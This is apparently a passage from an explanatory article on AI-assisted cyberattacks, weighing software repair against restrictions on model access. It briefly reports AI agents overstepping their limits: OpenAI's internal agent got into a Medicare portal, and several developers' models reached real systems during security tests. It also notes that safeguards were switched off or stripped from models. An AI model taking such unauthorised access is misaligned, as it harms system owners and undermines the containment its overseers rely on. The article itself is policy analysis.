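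Design can reduce the harm from deception, even though it can't stop people from being deceived. A passkey, which the NCSC recommends, is a secret that stays on the user's device and works only with the website that created it. If a coach follows a link to a convincing copy of the coaches' site, the device won't use the passkey there, and the coach has no password to type in by mistake. Emotet's emails usually carried Office documents containing macros, which are small programs. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet by default. Emotet's operators, who had rebuilt their network by then, had to switch to other kinds of file, but the change didn't stop them.

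A passkey does not stop a scammer from persuading a properly logged-in employee to pay a false invoice. AI may make that kind of deception easier, and better code will do very little to prevent it.

### Software, models or both

Those who favor concentrating on software argue that repairing a flaw closes it to every attacker, whatever model they use. Most of the attackers using ARTEX ran cheap Chinese models, and Martin reports that others bought access from illegal resellers. Tighter rules at the leading American companies would have done little to stop them. Caruana's column, with its example of an unlocked window, supports this side of the dispute, as does much of the NCSC's advice.

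The usual reply is that the repairs won't come in time. The remedies have existed for decades, but the incentives to adopt them are still weak, and the main European requirements don't take effect for another year. Millions of owners would have to act, including many who don't know what software they run. Past attacks are also a poor guide to what stronger models will make possible, and Mythos Preview has already taken control of fully patched programs in tests.

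One argument for restricting access to models is that far fewer companies need to cooperate. A handful of developers train the most capable models, and they can refuse requests, ban accounts, and give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The models that solved Zero Energy had their safeguards switched off. If those safeguards work, they are much of what prevents the public from using such models to take over a well-run network cheaply.

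But such restrictions don't last. According to the NCSC, open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months, so similar abilities will probably reach them during 2027. A user can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and no company can ban that user's account. Restrictions also hinder defenders, because an owner testing a website and a criminal attacking it make nearly identical requests. And limits on customers don't cover the developers themselves. OpenAI's own internal agent got into the Medicare portal. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as exposed credentials. The companies need better internal containment to prevent such cases.

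A combined policy would use the time gained from the restrictions to make repairs. Four to six months is about three or four times Verizon's median time for fully installing a patch, so it is long enough to fix the flaws that the newest model finds, if owners act. It is far too short to rewrite old software or replace the systems that Horne complains about.

One objection is that the head start goes mainly to large companies and well-known open-source projects. The small firm that wrote the gym's booking software is unlikely to be on a list of trusted defenders, so it would face the same attackers a few months later without having had the tools. The companies that decide who is trusted also have a commercial interest in the arrangement, because they sell the restricted models. Government programmes could fill part of the gap. Britain has set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI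 to look for vulnerabilities across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents.

Chismon, of the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defence isn't yet reliable enough to run unsupervised. In its annual report, the agency nevertheless expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders in the longer term, because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. Both can be true, and together they make a fairly good argument for delay, since a few months matter most while attackers are temporarily ahead.

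The argument for delay is weaker if the attackers' lead isn't temporary. If AI helps software makers fix existing flaws and safe defaults keep new ones out, each new model should find fewer flaws than the one before. But if coding agents keep adding flaws at the rates measured in 2025 and early 2026, every new model will start another race between attackers and the people patching the software, and another few months' delay will only postpone it.
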